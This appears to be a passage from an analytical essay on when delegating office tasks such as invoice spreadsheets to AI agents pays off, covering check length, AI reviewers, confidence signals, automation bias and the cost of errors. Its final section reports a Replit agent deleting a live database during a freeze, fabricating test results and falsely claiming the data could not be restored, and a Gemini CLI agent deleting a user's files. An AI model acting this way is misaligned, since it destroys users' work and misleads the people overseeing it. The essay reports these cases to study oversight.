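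If quality swings unpredictably around the threshold, a sample provides some information about its own batch. Deming recommends a scheme by Joyce Orsini for this case. When k₂ is between 10 and 1,000 times k₁, the factory tests 200 parts and inspects the rest of the batch only if it finds a defect. The ratio in the invoice task is 48, which is within that range, but a firm with 20 departments produces only 80 quarterly spreadsheets a year and would need two and a half years to produce 200.

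Small numbers also make it hard to notice a change in the agent's success rate. Suppose it falls from 99% to 90% after an update, while the manager still checks only one spreadsheet in ten. On average, the manager would go through about 140 spreadsheets before catching an error, and would lose 1.6 hours more on each than by checking them all. Concentrating the checks after a known change, such as a new version of the model, makes more sense. Checking the next 20 spreadsheets would give a 77% chance of catching at least one error.

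Rerunning the agent on old quarters with known totals is even faster, because comparing two totals takes a minute and misses very few errors. However, old invoices won't show how the agent handles a new supplier's format, so the manager still needs to check some current work.

### How long to check

So far the check has had a fixed length and a fixed detection rate, but the manager can choose to look for ten minutes or two hours. The diminishing returns in the model by Huang and colleagues reflect theories of how people search. In one common version, every extra minute catches the same fraction of the errors that remain, so that

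d = 1 − e^(−kV).

A 45-minute check that catches 70% of wrong spreadsheets implies k = 1.6 per hour. The manager should keep checking until another minute would save less than a minute of expected loss.

| Success rate | Best length of check | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91 minutes | 91% |
| 90% | 66 minutes | 83% |
| 95% | 40 minutes | 65% |
| 98% | 5 minutes | 13% |

At 80% success, doubling the check to about an hour and a half increases the time saved by delegating from 2 minutes per spreadsheet to 48, so the manager in the running example was checking far too little. Adjusting the length of the check also widens the middle zone, which now runs from 68% to 98%.

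The curve is an assumption, though, and it probably overstates how much long checks catch. If an invoice never reached the folder, comparing the spreadsheet with the folder for another hour won't reveal that it's missing. Attention also fades, particularly when errors are rare.

Adding a different kind of check can catch errors that doing more of the same check would miss. Suppose the manager first compares the spreadsheet's grand total with the firm's accounts, which takes five minutes and exposes half of the wrong spreadsheets. If a spreadsheet passes, the manager then compares rows as before, which catches 70% of the remaining wrong ones. Together the two checks catch 85% of the wrong spreadsheets, and delegation saves 1.1 hours per task instead of two minutes.

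The two checks would catch the same errors in either order, but running the five-minute test first avoids a 45-minute review of work that the test would have rejected. In general, the check with the most rejections per hour of checking should come first, as long as those rejections are correct. A quick first check can also make the longer one unnecessary. When the agent succeeds 95% of the time, only 2.6% of the spreadsheets that pass the comparison of totals are wrong, which is below the 3% threshold.

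### Tests and AI reviewers as checks

Checking with an automatic test or a second AI takes almost none of the manager's time, so V is close to zero. But the check can still do harm if it rejects too much good work.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a series of checks for code changes written by AI agents, starting with those that use the fewest resources. The system first rejected submissions that changed nothing, then those that introduced an error a program could detect without running the code. Next it wrote a test, which it kept only if the unmodified program failed it. A small AI model reviewed whatever was left. On 121 changes by GPT-5.4, the system rejected 76% of the defective ones and 66% of the good ones.

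At those rates, delegating the invoice task would take 4.9 hours on average even if the check took no time, compared with 4 hours by hand. The AI reviewer caused 19 of the 21 false rejections. The generated tests were informative only when a change failed one, in which case it was defective 82% of the time. Changes that passed were correct only 30% of the time, hardly more than the 26% rate for all changes.

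The reviewers did much better when Guo and colleagues gave them the official test results, which a real user wouldn't have. GPT-4.1 caught 69% of defects and rejected 62% of good changes without the test results, but judged all 122 changes correctly with them. Larger models weren't reliably better reviewers. For the manager, this suggests that giving an AI reviewer the total from the accounts would help more than paying for a bigger model.

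A reviewer's value also depends on who wrote the work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, and a reviewer kept or rewrote each one without running it.

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | Share right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 72% → 90% |
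| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 72% → 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91% → 83% |

GPT-5.5's reviews improved its own drafts but made Claude's worse, mainly because few of Claude's drafts had errors to fix and many were correct programs that a review could break. Having Claude review GPT-5.5's drafts raised the cost from $0.19 to $0.44 per problem, which is trivial compared with the cost of a programmer's time.

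AI reviewers find far less of what people object to in ordinary projects than in contest problems, which have clear right answers. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), none of eight models found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised about code changes. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) looked at reviews of the instruction files that developers write for agents, where the two better AI reviewers found under 4%. One of them praised a file's folder structure as correct when a human had flagged it as an error. Human reviewers also raise matters of taste, so these percentages understate d for outright errors. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that agents instructed to find every issue also raised many spurious ones.

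### When author and reviewer share mistakes

A reviewer is likely to approve a mistake it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model acting as judge overrated weaker models because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct.

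Adding more reviewers runs into the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

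Suppose the manager adds a free second reviewer that also catches 70% of wrong spreadsheets. If the correlation between the reviewers' misses is 0.56, 21% of wrong spreadsheets would get past both reviewers, instead of the 9% expected if their misses were independent, and delegation would save 0.7 hours per task instead of 1.55. Judging responses differs from checking invoices, so the correlation for invoices could be higher or lower.

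Less similar reviewers help, up to a point. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. But a majority vote of six leading models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than a vote of only the three leading models from different companies.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the mixed pair may have beaten Claude alone only because the other model is a better reviewer. The evidence is weak because none of the records of Claude's reviews includes the original output.

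Deming preferred to check critical office work by having two people do the calculation separately and a machine compare the results. Two clerks will rarely reach the same wrong total. Agreement between two AI agents is weaker evidence that the total is right, because both might misread the tax column in the same way.

### Checking only the suspicious outputs

The all-or-none rule applies when the manager can't tell one output from another before checking. If some spreadsheets look riskier than others, the same threshold applies to each one separately, so a spreadsheet is worth checking if its own chance of being wrong exceeds 3%.

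The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked in the 1950s on machines that read printed characters. Under Chow's reject rule, the machine passes a character to a person whenever the chance of misreading it exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. In later research on "learning to defer", a system learns to pass on the cases a person would handle better, so its choices depend on the person's weaknesses as well as its own.

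Suppose a warning signal flags 30% of the agent's spreadsheets, including 80% of the wrong ones. If the agent is right 92% of the time, only 2.3% of the unflagged spreadsheets are wrong, so the manager can skip them and spend 70% less time checking. The net saving is only about 7 minutes per task, because a few more errors get through, but that time matters more if reviews are piling up.

At 80% success, 5.7% of the unflagged spreadsheets are wrong, so they still need checking. But the signal is more valuable here, because 53% of the flagged spreadsheets are wrong. Checking one of those and dealing with the consequences would take 8.6 hours on average, so the manager should throw them away unread and do those tasks by hand. Delegation then saves 1.4 hours per task instead of two minutes.

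Disagreement between reviews can be such a signal. In *SecProbe* (2026), a test of how well agents repair security flaws, GPT-5.6 Luna rated each of 353 repairs twice, in separate runs. The two ratings differed by more than 20 points out of 100 for 41 repairs, and experts judged 29 of those 41 incomplete. Experts also found 8 incomplete repairs among 100 that had passed the tests. However, the model was given a correct repair for comparison, and a manager with a new quarter's invoices doesn't have a correct version to compare them with.

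### Whether agents' confidence is a good enough signal

The easiest signal to get is the agent's own estimate of whether its work is right. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. After one agent finished, a second agent running the same model inspected the result and estimated the chance it was correct.

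| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Selective checking depends on whether wrong outputs get lower estimates than right ones. Inflated estimates are a smaller problem, because a manager with past results can correct for an agent that consistently estimates a 73% chance of success when the real rate is 35%. The AUROC measures how well the estimates separate right outputs from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

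The warning signal in the invoice example would need an AUROC of roughly 0.85 to 0.9, assuming the estimates for right and wrong work follow bell curves of equal width. The best result in Kaddour and colleagues' study was 0.64. If the agent got 92% of the spreadsheets right, a signal that weak would catch just under half of the wrong ones by flagging 30% of all spreadsheets. About 6% of the unflagged spreadsheets would still be wrong, so the manager would have to check all the unflagged ones too.

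Claude reached 0.64 both when it made the estimate before anyone had attempted the task and when it was told to look for bugs in the finished work. For all three models, estimates made beforehand were slightly better than ordinary reviews, possibly because seeing a plausible-looking solution raises a model's confidence. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may judge their work better.

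Training can improve how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for confidence that matched the outcome of simulated household, text-game and shopping tasks. The AUROC rose from near 0.5, which is chance, to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of that reflects how far along the agent was, since the number of steps taken and the length of the output predicted success about as well in two of the three settings. With further training on the household tasks, the agent learned to recognize which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its confidence would therefore help a manager more in choosing which tasks to delegate than in choosing which of two spreadsheets made for the same task to trust.

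Other methods don't use what the agent says about itself. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) computed confidence from the whole record of an agent's run and beat standard methods on eight benchmarks. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) got better predictions from small models' internal activity than from their outputs, but customers of commercial models usually can't see that activity.

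A manager who has only the agent's answers can at least ask narrower questions. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models' confidence was much more accurate for one specific requirement than for a whole code change. So asking whether a spreadsheet includes both of a supplier's March invoices will probably get a more useful answer than asking whether the spreadsheet is right.

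## Why people miss the errors of a mostly reliable machine

The detection rate depends on how often the agent errs as well as on how long the manager checks. Suppose an agent gets 80% of spreadsheets right and the manager catches 90% of the wrong ones, so 2.0% of tasks end in silent failure. A better agent then gets 95% right, making a quarter as many errors. After months of correct totals, the manager reads less carefully and catches only half of the wrong spreadsheets, so silent failures rise to 2.5%.

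Delegation still takes less time with the better agent, because the manager redoes fewer spreadsheets. If each silent failure loses 40 hours, the average falls from 2.52 hours per task to 2.10. It would have fallen to 1.38 if the manager had kept catching 90% of the errors, so inattention wipes out almost two-thirds of the potential time savings. If a silent failure took more than 124 hours to put right, delegating to the better agent would take longer than delegating to the worse one.

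Some drop in detection is sensible, since the checking rule favors shorter checks as errors become rarer. On the search curve used earlier, the best length of check is the one at which

(1 − p)(1 − d) = 1/(k(L − H)).

The left side is the share of silent failures. The right side doesn't contain the success rate, so in the invoice task the share is about 1.7% whether the agent gets 80% or 95% right. As the agent improves from 80% to 95%, a manager who follows the rule lets d fall from 91% to 65%, which saves time but doesn't reduce silent failures. Harm comes when d falls further, or when it falls while the check still takes 45 minutes.

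### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means choosing to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse happens when designers and managers automate a job without considering how well people will do the work left to them.

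Over-delegation is misuse. A manager who passes on spreadsheets from the 80% agent unchecked loses more than 4 hours on each, compared with doing them by hand. Someone who still does the spreadsheets by hand when the agent gets 98% right loses almost 3 hours on each, and this under-delegation is disuse. A firm that asks one manager to approve 40 spreadsheets a day is requiring 30 hours of checking a day, which is abuse in this sense and will probably cause misuse as well.

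Disuse commonly starts with false alarms, which often happen because designers set an alarm without considering how rare the problem is. With the warning signal from the previous section and an agent that is right 92% of the time, 79% of the flagged spreadsheets are correct. A manager who opens about four correct spreadsheets for every faulty one may well start ignoring the flags, even though the signal is useful.

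People can also get too little from an aid they do consult. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants made yes-or-no judgments with an aid that showed its verdict and how certain it was. The aid was sensitive enough to be right about 93% of the time when yes and no are equally common. Participants combined its verdicts with their own about as poorly as the least efficient method the researchers modeled, and much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs.

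*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces misuse and disuse partly to wrong estimates of the value of the automated and manual options. That fits the break-even formula, where overrating p leads to misuse and underrating it leads to disuse. But people can also rely too much on a machine they underrate, as they did in one of the experiments below.

### Watching a machine that seldom changes

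The classic experiments on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of automation that seems to be working, used a simple flight simulator. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored four meters. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The computer fixed most of them, and the participants had to catch the rest.

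For some participants, the computer caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56%. For the others, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. After 40 minutes, participants with the alternating computer were catching over 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while the rate stayed low for those with the constant computer. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up with the other group.

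This result supports the opening example less strongly than it may seem to. People became inattentive because the computer's reliability was constant. Within the constant group, participants with the 87.5% reliable computer did not do significantly worse than those with the 56% one. Both computers were also much less reliable than the agents people would be most tempted to stop checking.

Reliable automation makes people miss errors only when they also have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, report two experiments with 40 participants in all. When participants had only the meters to watch, they detected the automation's failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. An office manager who checks spreadsheets in a quiet hour is closer to that condition than one who checks them between phone calls.

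### Silence and bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own judgment. Researchers who study it distinguish errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the aid didn't mention it, from errors of commission, where people follow the aid's wrong recommendation. Someone checking an agent's spreadsheet can overlook a missing invoice that the agent never mentioned, or accept a wrong total that contradicts the invoice beside it.

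*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment on both kinds of error that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students did a flight task in which 100 events called for a button press. Half the students had an aid that announced events and said what to do. It stayed silent on six events and gave the wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters told the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right.

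Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, though the correct information was on the same screen. They relied on the aid even though they underestimated it, putting its reliability at about 81% when it announced 94% of events. So a manager who knows the agent's true error rate can't count on that knowledge to keep the check thorough.

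The aid helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. But the aid alone was right on 88, so the students supervising it added less than one correct response on average. The averages imply that they caught between five and six of the aid's 12 failures, a detection rate of 47%, and got about five of the other 88 events wrong.

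Unreliable aids can leave people worse off than no aid. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, combines 35 results from 20 studies of aids such as alarms. A regression on those results estimated that people did better with an aid than without one when its reliability was above about 70%, and worse when it was below that.

An aid that people could ignore without effort would never make them worse off, so the 70% threshold reflects how hard bad advice is to ignore. Reliability also mattered more when the workload was heavy, presumably because busy people depended on the aid to free their attention for other tasks. The threshold doesn't transfer directly to delegation, because in those studies the person still did the task and the aid saved little of the own cost H. The break-even rate for delegating also depends on times and losses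 that a general threshold leaves out.

### Searching for something rare

Research on visual search comes closest to showing what happens as errors become rarer. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in cluttered pictures and varied how often a target was present. According to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of pictures with a target fell from 50% to 1%. This matters in medicine because breast screening finds only three or four cancers in every 1,000 women, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes.

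People searching for rare targets demand more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people shifted strongly toward answering "absent" when targets were rare. Their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't change significantly.

A shift of this kind moves the detection rate and the false alarm rate together. Consider a reviewer who catches 84% of wrong spreadsheets and rejects 16% of right ones. If the reviewer became more willing to approve but stayed equally able to tell right from wrong, standard signal detection theory gives a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 2%. When the agent succeeds 95% of the time, the invoice task averages 2.09 hours with the strict reviewer and 2.19 with the lenient one. The difference is only 6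 minutes because the strict reviewer makes the firm redo so much sound work. If each missed error lost the firm 80 hours instead of 40, the difference would be 47 minutes.

People may also miss errors because they don't look properly. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students searching for rare letters. The students missed 32% of the targets, and in more than half of those misses they never looked at the target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to drifting attention, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. A manager who compares every row with its invoice and ticks it off at least avoids leaving rows unread.

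The size of the effect depends on whether people learn how well they did. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told participants after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In recent experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the shift disappeared without the feedback. Managers rarely hear whether the spreadsheets they approved were right, so the effect may be smaller for them than in the laboratory. Small studies in the meta-analysis also tended to report the largest shifts, which may mean that journals favored striking results.

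### Professionals given wrong AI advice

Trials with doctors show that professional training doesn't fully protect people from bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

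*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, tested a current type of assistant. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. If the errors affected only the three faulty cases, they lowered scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points on average.

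Experience mattered more for the radiologists than the older research would suggest. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in how rarity affected them. Both results may be true, since knowing what a tumor looks like could help a radiologist reject a bad suggestion but not help them stay alert through hundreds of normal scans.

However, neither trial tests the opening example. The advice was wrong in 30% of cases in one and 50% in the other, and neither varied that rate to see whether doctors overlook a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. The doctors were also making the diagnosis themselves, not reviewing completed work. The trials show that d can be low among professionals, but not how much it falls as an agent improves.

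People may also check less carefully when errors are more likely. Huang and colleagues cite research by Zhang and Deniz in which workers relied more on AI advice for harder tasks, where the advice was less accurate. A manager who followed that pattern would check the easy suppliers' rows carefully and trust the agent on the handwritten invoices.

### Paying someone to stay alert

Reviewers may also become less careful because they have too little incentive to stay attentive. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, that the pay needed to ensure careful oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A reviewer then spends nearly all their effort confirming correct work, and the firm can't easily tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.

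Suppose the firm hires a reviewer for the invoice spreadsheets and has someone else redo the ones the reviewer rejects. A real check takes the reviewer 0.75 hours, which the firm can't observe, and catches 70% of errors. Checking changes the outcome in only (1 − p)d of cases, so the bonus must be worth at least V/((1 − p)d) for the reviewer to do better by checking than by approving everything unread. The total the firm pays depends on what triggers the bonus.

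| Success rate | Bonus needed, in hours' pay | Average payout per spreadsheet if the firm rewards caught errors | Average payout if it rewards spreadsheets with no later error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.4 | 0.75 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 95% | 21 | 0.75 hours | 21 hours |
| 99% | 107 | 0.75 hours | 107 hours |

A firm that pays a bonus when no trouble appears has to pay it nearly every time, even if the reviewer did nothing, and even at 80% it would pay more than the four hours the task takes by hand. A bonus for each caught error keeps the average payout at 0.75 hours, because the firm pays only when there was an error to catch. Somebody still has to confirm each reported error, and a reviewer paid once in 143 spreadsheets would probably want extra for the risk. So the paradox is severe only where the firm can't observe good checking directly, for instance when it learns about errors only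 through the damage they cause.

Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational firm might delay adopting a better AI, do without oversight and accept the occasional failure, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its people engaged. They also see a benefit in AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people can then concentrate on the tasks it does poorly.

Evidence on rewards is limited. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the experimenters rewarded some targets more than others. But when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. Rewards can therefore make people somewhat more vigilant, but apparently not enough to cancel the effect of rarity.

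Huang and colleagues add that a worker may have less at stake than the employer. If the manager personally bore only 10 of the 40 hours lost to an accepted error, checking would be worthwhile for the manager only when more than 18% of spreadsheets were wrong, compared with 3% for the firm. At a 10% error rate, a manager could rationally skip the check even though this would harm the firm. Huang and colleagues suggest fixed procedures for checking and rewards for substantive checks.

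### Remedies that people have tested

Planting errors makes them less rare. In many countries, software already inserts fictitious weapons into airport X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterward. When Becker and colleagues scattered 50 extra searches with a known target among 150 real ones, students found 75.6% of the real targets instead of 68.0%. The false alarm rate didn't rise in the experiments where they compared it.

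In another of their experiments, 67 students looked for two kinds of target but saw planted examples of only one. They improved only at finding that kind. A manager who plants wrong totals would therefore learn to look for wrong totals, but might still miss an invoice that the agent assigned to the wrong department.

Planting one error for every three real spreadsheets also adds 15 minutes of checking per real spreadsheet, plus the time to make and remove the planted errors. If the detection rate rose by the same 7.6 points as in the experiment, the manager would save 33 minutes per task at 80% success but only 8 at 95%, before subtracting this extra work. Planting that many would therefore lose time with the better agent, unless detection improves more when natural errors are rarer. A few planted errors might still be worthwhile to measure d and to let a firm reward checking it can't otherwise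 observe.

Other studies of adding extra targets or test cases have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people read each scan.

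A second person doesn't reliably help either. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the flight task. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone, although the second student in each pair was also doing arithmetic. Becker and colleagues list one study in which a second searcher reduced the rare-target problem and another in which it didn't. The earlier calculation assumed that a colleague independently catches 70% of what the manager missed, which is therefore optimistic for people as well as for AI reviewers.

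In the same experiment, neither telling people that they must verify the aid's directives nor putting the word "Verify" beside each one had a significant effect. Explaining automation bias to them beforehand reduced the wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 of six to 2.59, but had no effect on how they handled events the aid failed to announce. That is still a good result for a short briefing, though the Pakistani doctors' results show that even 20 hours of training doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors.

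Accountability has a similar record. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and Heers reported a simulator experiment in which making "glass-cockpit" pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, whether or not the experimenters had made them accountable. But conscientious pilots may be more likely to report that feeling, so a firm can't assume that putting a manager's name on every spreadsheet would lead to more checking and fewer errors.

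A more promising approach is to make people form their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people decide first, wait, or ask for the AI's advice. In the 199-person study, people using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the advice with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. For a delegated task, a full independent judgment costs H, which removes the reason for delegating. The manager could instead write down a rough figure for each department before opening the spreadsheet, which takes a few minutes and exposes large errors but not small ones.

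A firm could also make reviewers more vigilant by exaggerating how often they miss errors. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which such feedback made people more willing to report a target, but in a mammography task it made them too willing, causing false alarms. The firm would also be lying to its staff about their work.

### How far the laboratory results apply to experts

Many of these experiments used students who had no stake in the outcome and had learned the task only minutes earlier. A manager who has handled the firm's invoices for years knows roughly what each department spends, can take as long as the check needs, and will have to explain a wrong total. The complacency effect also disappeared when people had nothing else to monitor. Some evidence from firms suggests that reviewers have become stricter about AI-assisted work.

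Expertise helps most when an error looks odd to someone who knows the material. A manager would notice if a department that usually spends 20,000 euros showed only 2,000, but experience wouldn't help the manager spot an ordinary total that leaves out one ordinary invoice. Even experienced radiologists and airport screeners miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

The better reason to doubt the opening example is that it assumes a much steeper decline in detection than Wolfe's experiment found. In that experiment, targets became 50 times rarer and people missed them about four times as often, so missed targets fell from 3.5 to 0.3 per 100 pictures. In the opening example, errors become only four times rarer, but the manager misses them five times as often. If the manager caught 90% of errors at first, that rate would have to drop below 60% before the better agent caused more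 silent failures. If the manager caught 70% at first, as in the running example, silent failures would fall from 6% to 5% even if the manager stopped noticing errors altogether.

Switching to a more reliable agent should therefore reduce silent failures, but by proportionally less than it reduces errors. If errors fall from 20% to 5% while the share the manager misses rises from 30% to 60%, silent failures fall from 6% to 3%. They would fall to 1.5% if the manager still missed only 30% of errors. In the invoice task, the extra 1.5 percentage points are equivalent to about half an hour per spreadsheet.

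## What an accepted error costs and who pays for it

The invoice example assumes that every accepted error takes 40 hours to fix. Halving that figure would save about three times as much time as halving the length of the check. But 40 hours is an average, which can combine small mistakes that take about a day to fix with a rare one that takes more than a year. The manager who accepted the spreadsheet may do very little of that work.

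### What goes into the loss

Suppose a manager accepts a department total that leaves out two invoices, and somebody notices two weeks later. An ordinary error like this might take 10 hours in all to deal with.

| Part of the loss | In the invoice task | Hours | Who spends them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Finding the missing invoices and correcting the total | 1 | The manager |
| Work built on the error | Redoing two reports that used the total | 4 | A colleague in finance |
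| Harm to others | Canceling orders the department can't afford | 5 | The department |

A productivity study that stopped the clock when the manager accepted the spreadsheet would miss the time lost afterward. With the 40-hour loss, the invoice task takes an average of 1.56 hours before acceptance and another 2.4 hours afterward, so the study would report a saving of 2.4 hours per spreadsheet when the real saving is two minutes. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of office workflows, makes the same point about national statistics. Estimates based on average time savings can overstate the gains if AI moves the rework to somebody else instead of removing it.

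Some errors also make their own discovery less likely. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes how meeting notes taken by software can leave out a task someone was supposed to get. People also skip meetings because they expect notes, which leaves fewer people who could correct the notes.

The longer an error goes undiscovered, the larger the other parts of the loss become. If one new report a week uses the wrong total and each takes two hours to correct, correcting them all takes 4 hours after two weeks and 26 after thirteen. The hours could grow faster if other people build on those reports, or stop growing once nobody needs the old total.

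Catalini and colleagues' economic theory makes the cost of verifying a task proportional to the time until it becomes clear whether the work was right. That takes milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for a venture capital investment. Somebody is answerable for a possible error throughout that time. Experienced checkers shorten the wait because they can foresee the outcome, but they charge more per hour.

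No repair data supports that assumption of proportionality. Deming gives figures of $30 to replace a bad circuit in a finished television and $500 to correct a bank error, which suggests that late discovery is expensive. But he gives only one figure for each kind of error, so the examples don't show how quickly the cost rises with delay. A firm could measure this by recording when each corrected error happened, when someone found it and how long the repair took.

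### Rare disasters and reversibility

Now suppose the agent can write to the firm's accounts. In 99% of accepted errors the loss is 10 hours. In the other 1%, the agent has overwritten the year's ledger and the staff spend 3,000 hours rebuilding it from paper. The average loss is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 3,000 = 39.9 hours.

Three-quarters of that average comes from the loss of the ledger, which the manager will probably never see. A firm that produces 80 spreadsheets a year and unknowingly accepts errors in 6% of them would lose its ledger about once in 21 years. Until then, every error the manager hears about takes 10 hours, so the manager would estimate a break-even success rate of 48%. The manager might then delegate to an agent that is right only 60% of the time, expecting to save about 40 minutes per spreadsheet, but would lose almost three hours per spreadsheet on average.

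A backup raises the saving from delegation more than a better check does. If restoring the ledger from a backup takes 100 hours, L falls from about 40 hours to 10.9, and the break-even success rate falls from 80% to 51%. For the agent that succeeds 80% of the time, delegating now saves 1.8 hours per spreadsheet instead of two minutes. Doubling the length of the check raised the saving only to 48 minutes. The backup also lets the manager stop checking once the agent gets more than 84% of spreadsheets right, compared with 97% before.

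The backup also makes the decision depend less on the share of accepted errors that are disasters, which nobody knows. Without a backup, the break-even rate would be 71% if that share were 0.5%, and 87% if it were 2%. With the backup, the break-even rate would rise only from 49% to 53% over the same range.

Backups work best against damage that people notice quickly. If a wrong total goes unnoticed for two months, every backup made in that time contains it. A backup also can't recall an email or reverse a payment. For those, the firm needs another way to limit the damage, such as a spending limit or a rule that a person must approve anything irreversible.

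### What documented cases can show

In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Fortune (2025) reported that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted it during a freeze on all changes. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had acted without authorization. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent had reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results.

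The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible. According to a blog post by Vanlightly, Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature, which also reverses database changes. Because the deletion was reversible, the agent's false statement about the rollback could have done more lasting damage than the deletion itself. If Lemkin had believed it, he would have lost the records in practice, even though a usable copy still existed. Safeguards like rollback therefore limit losses only for people who know about them without relying on the agent to tell them.

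A few days later, Vanlightly came across a second case, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, who was only trying it out.

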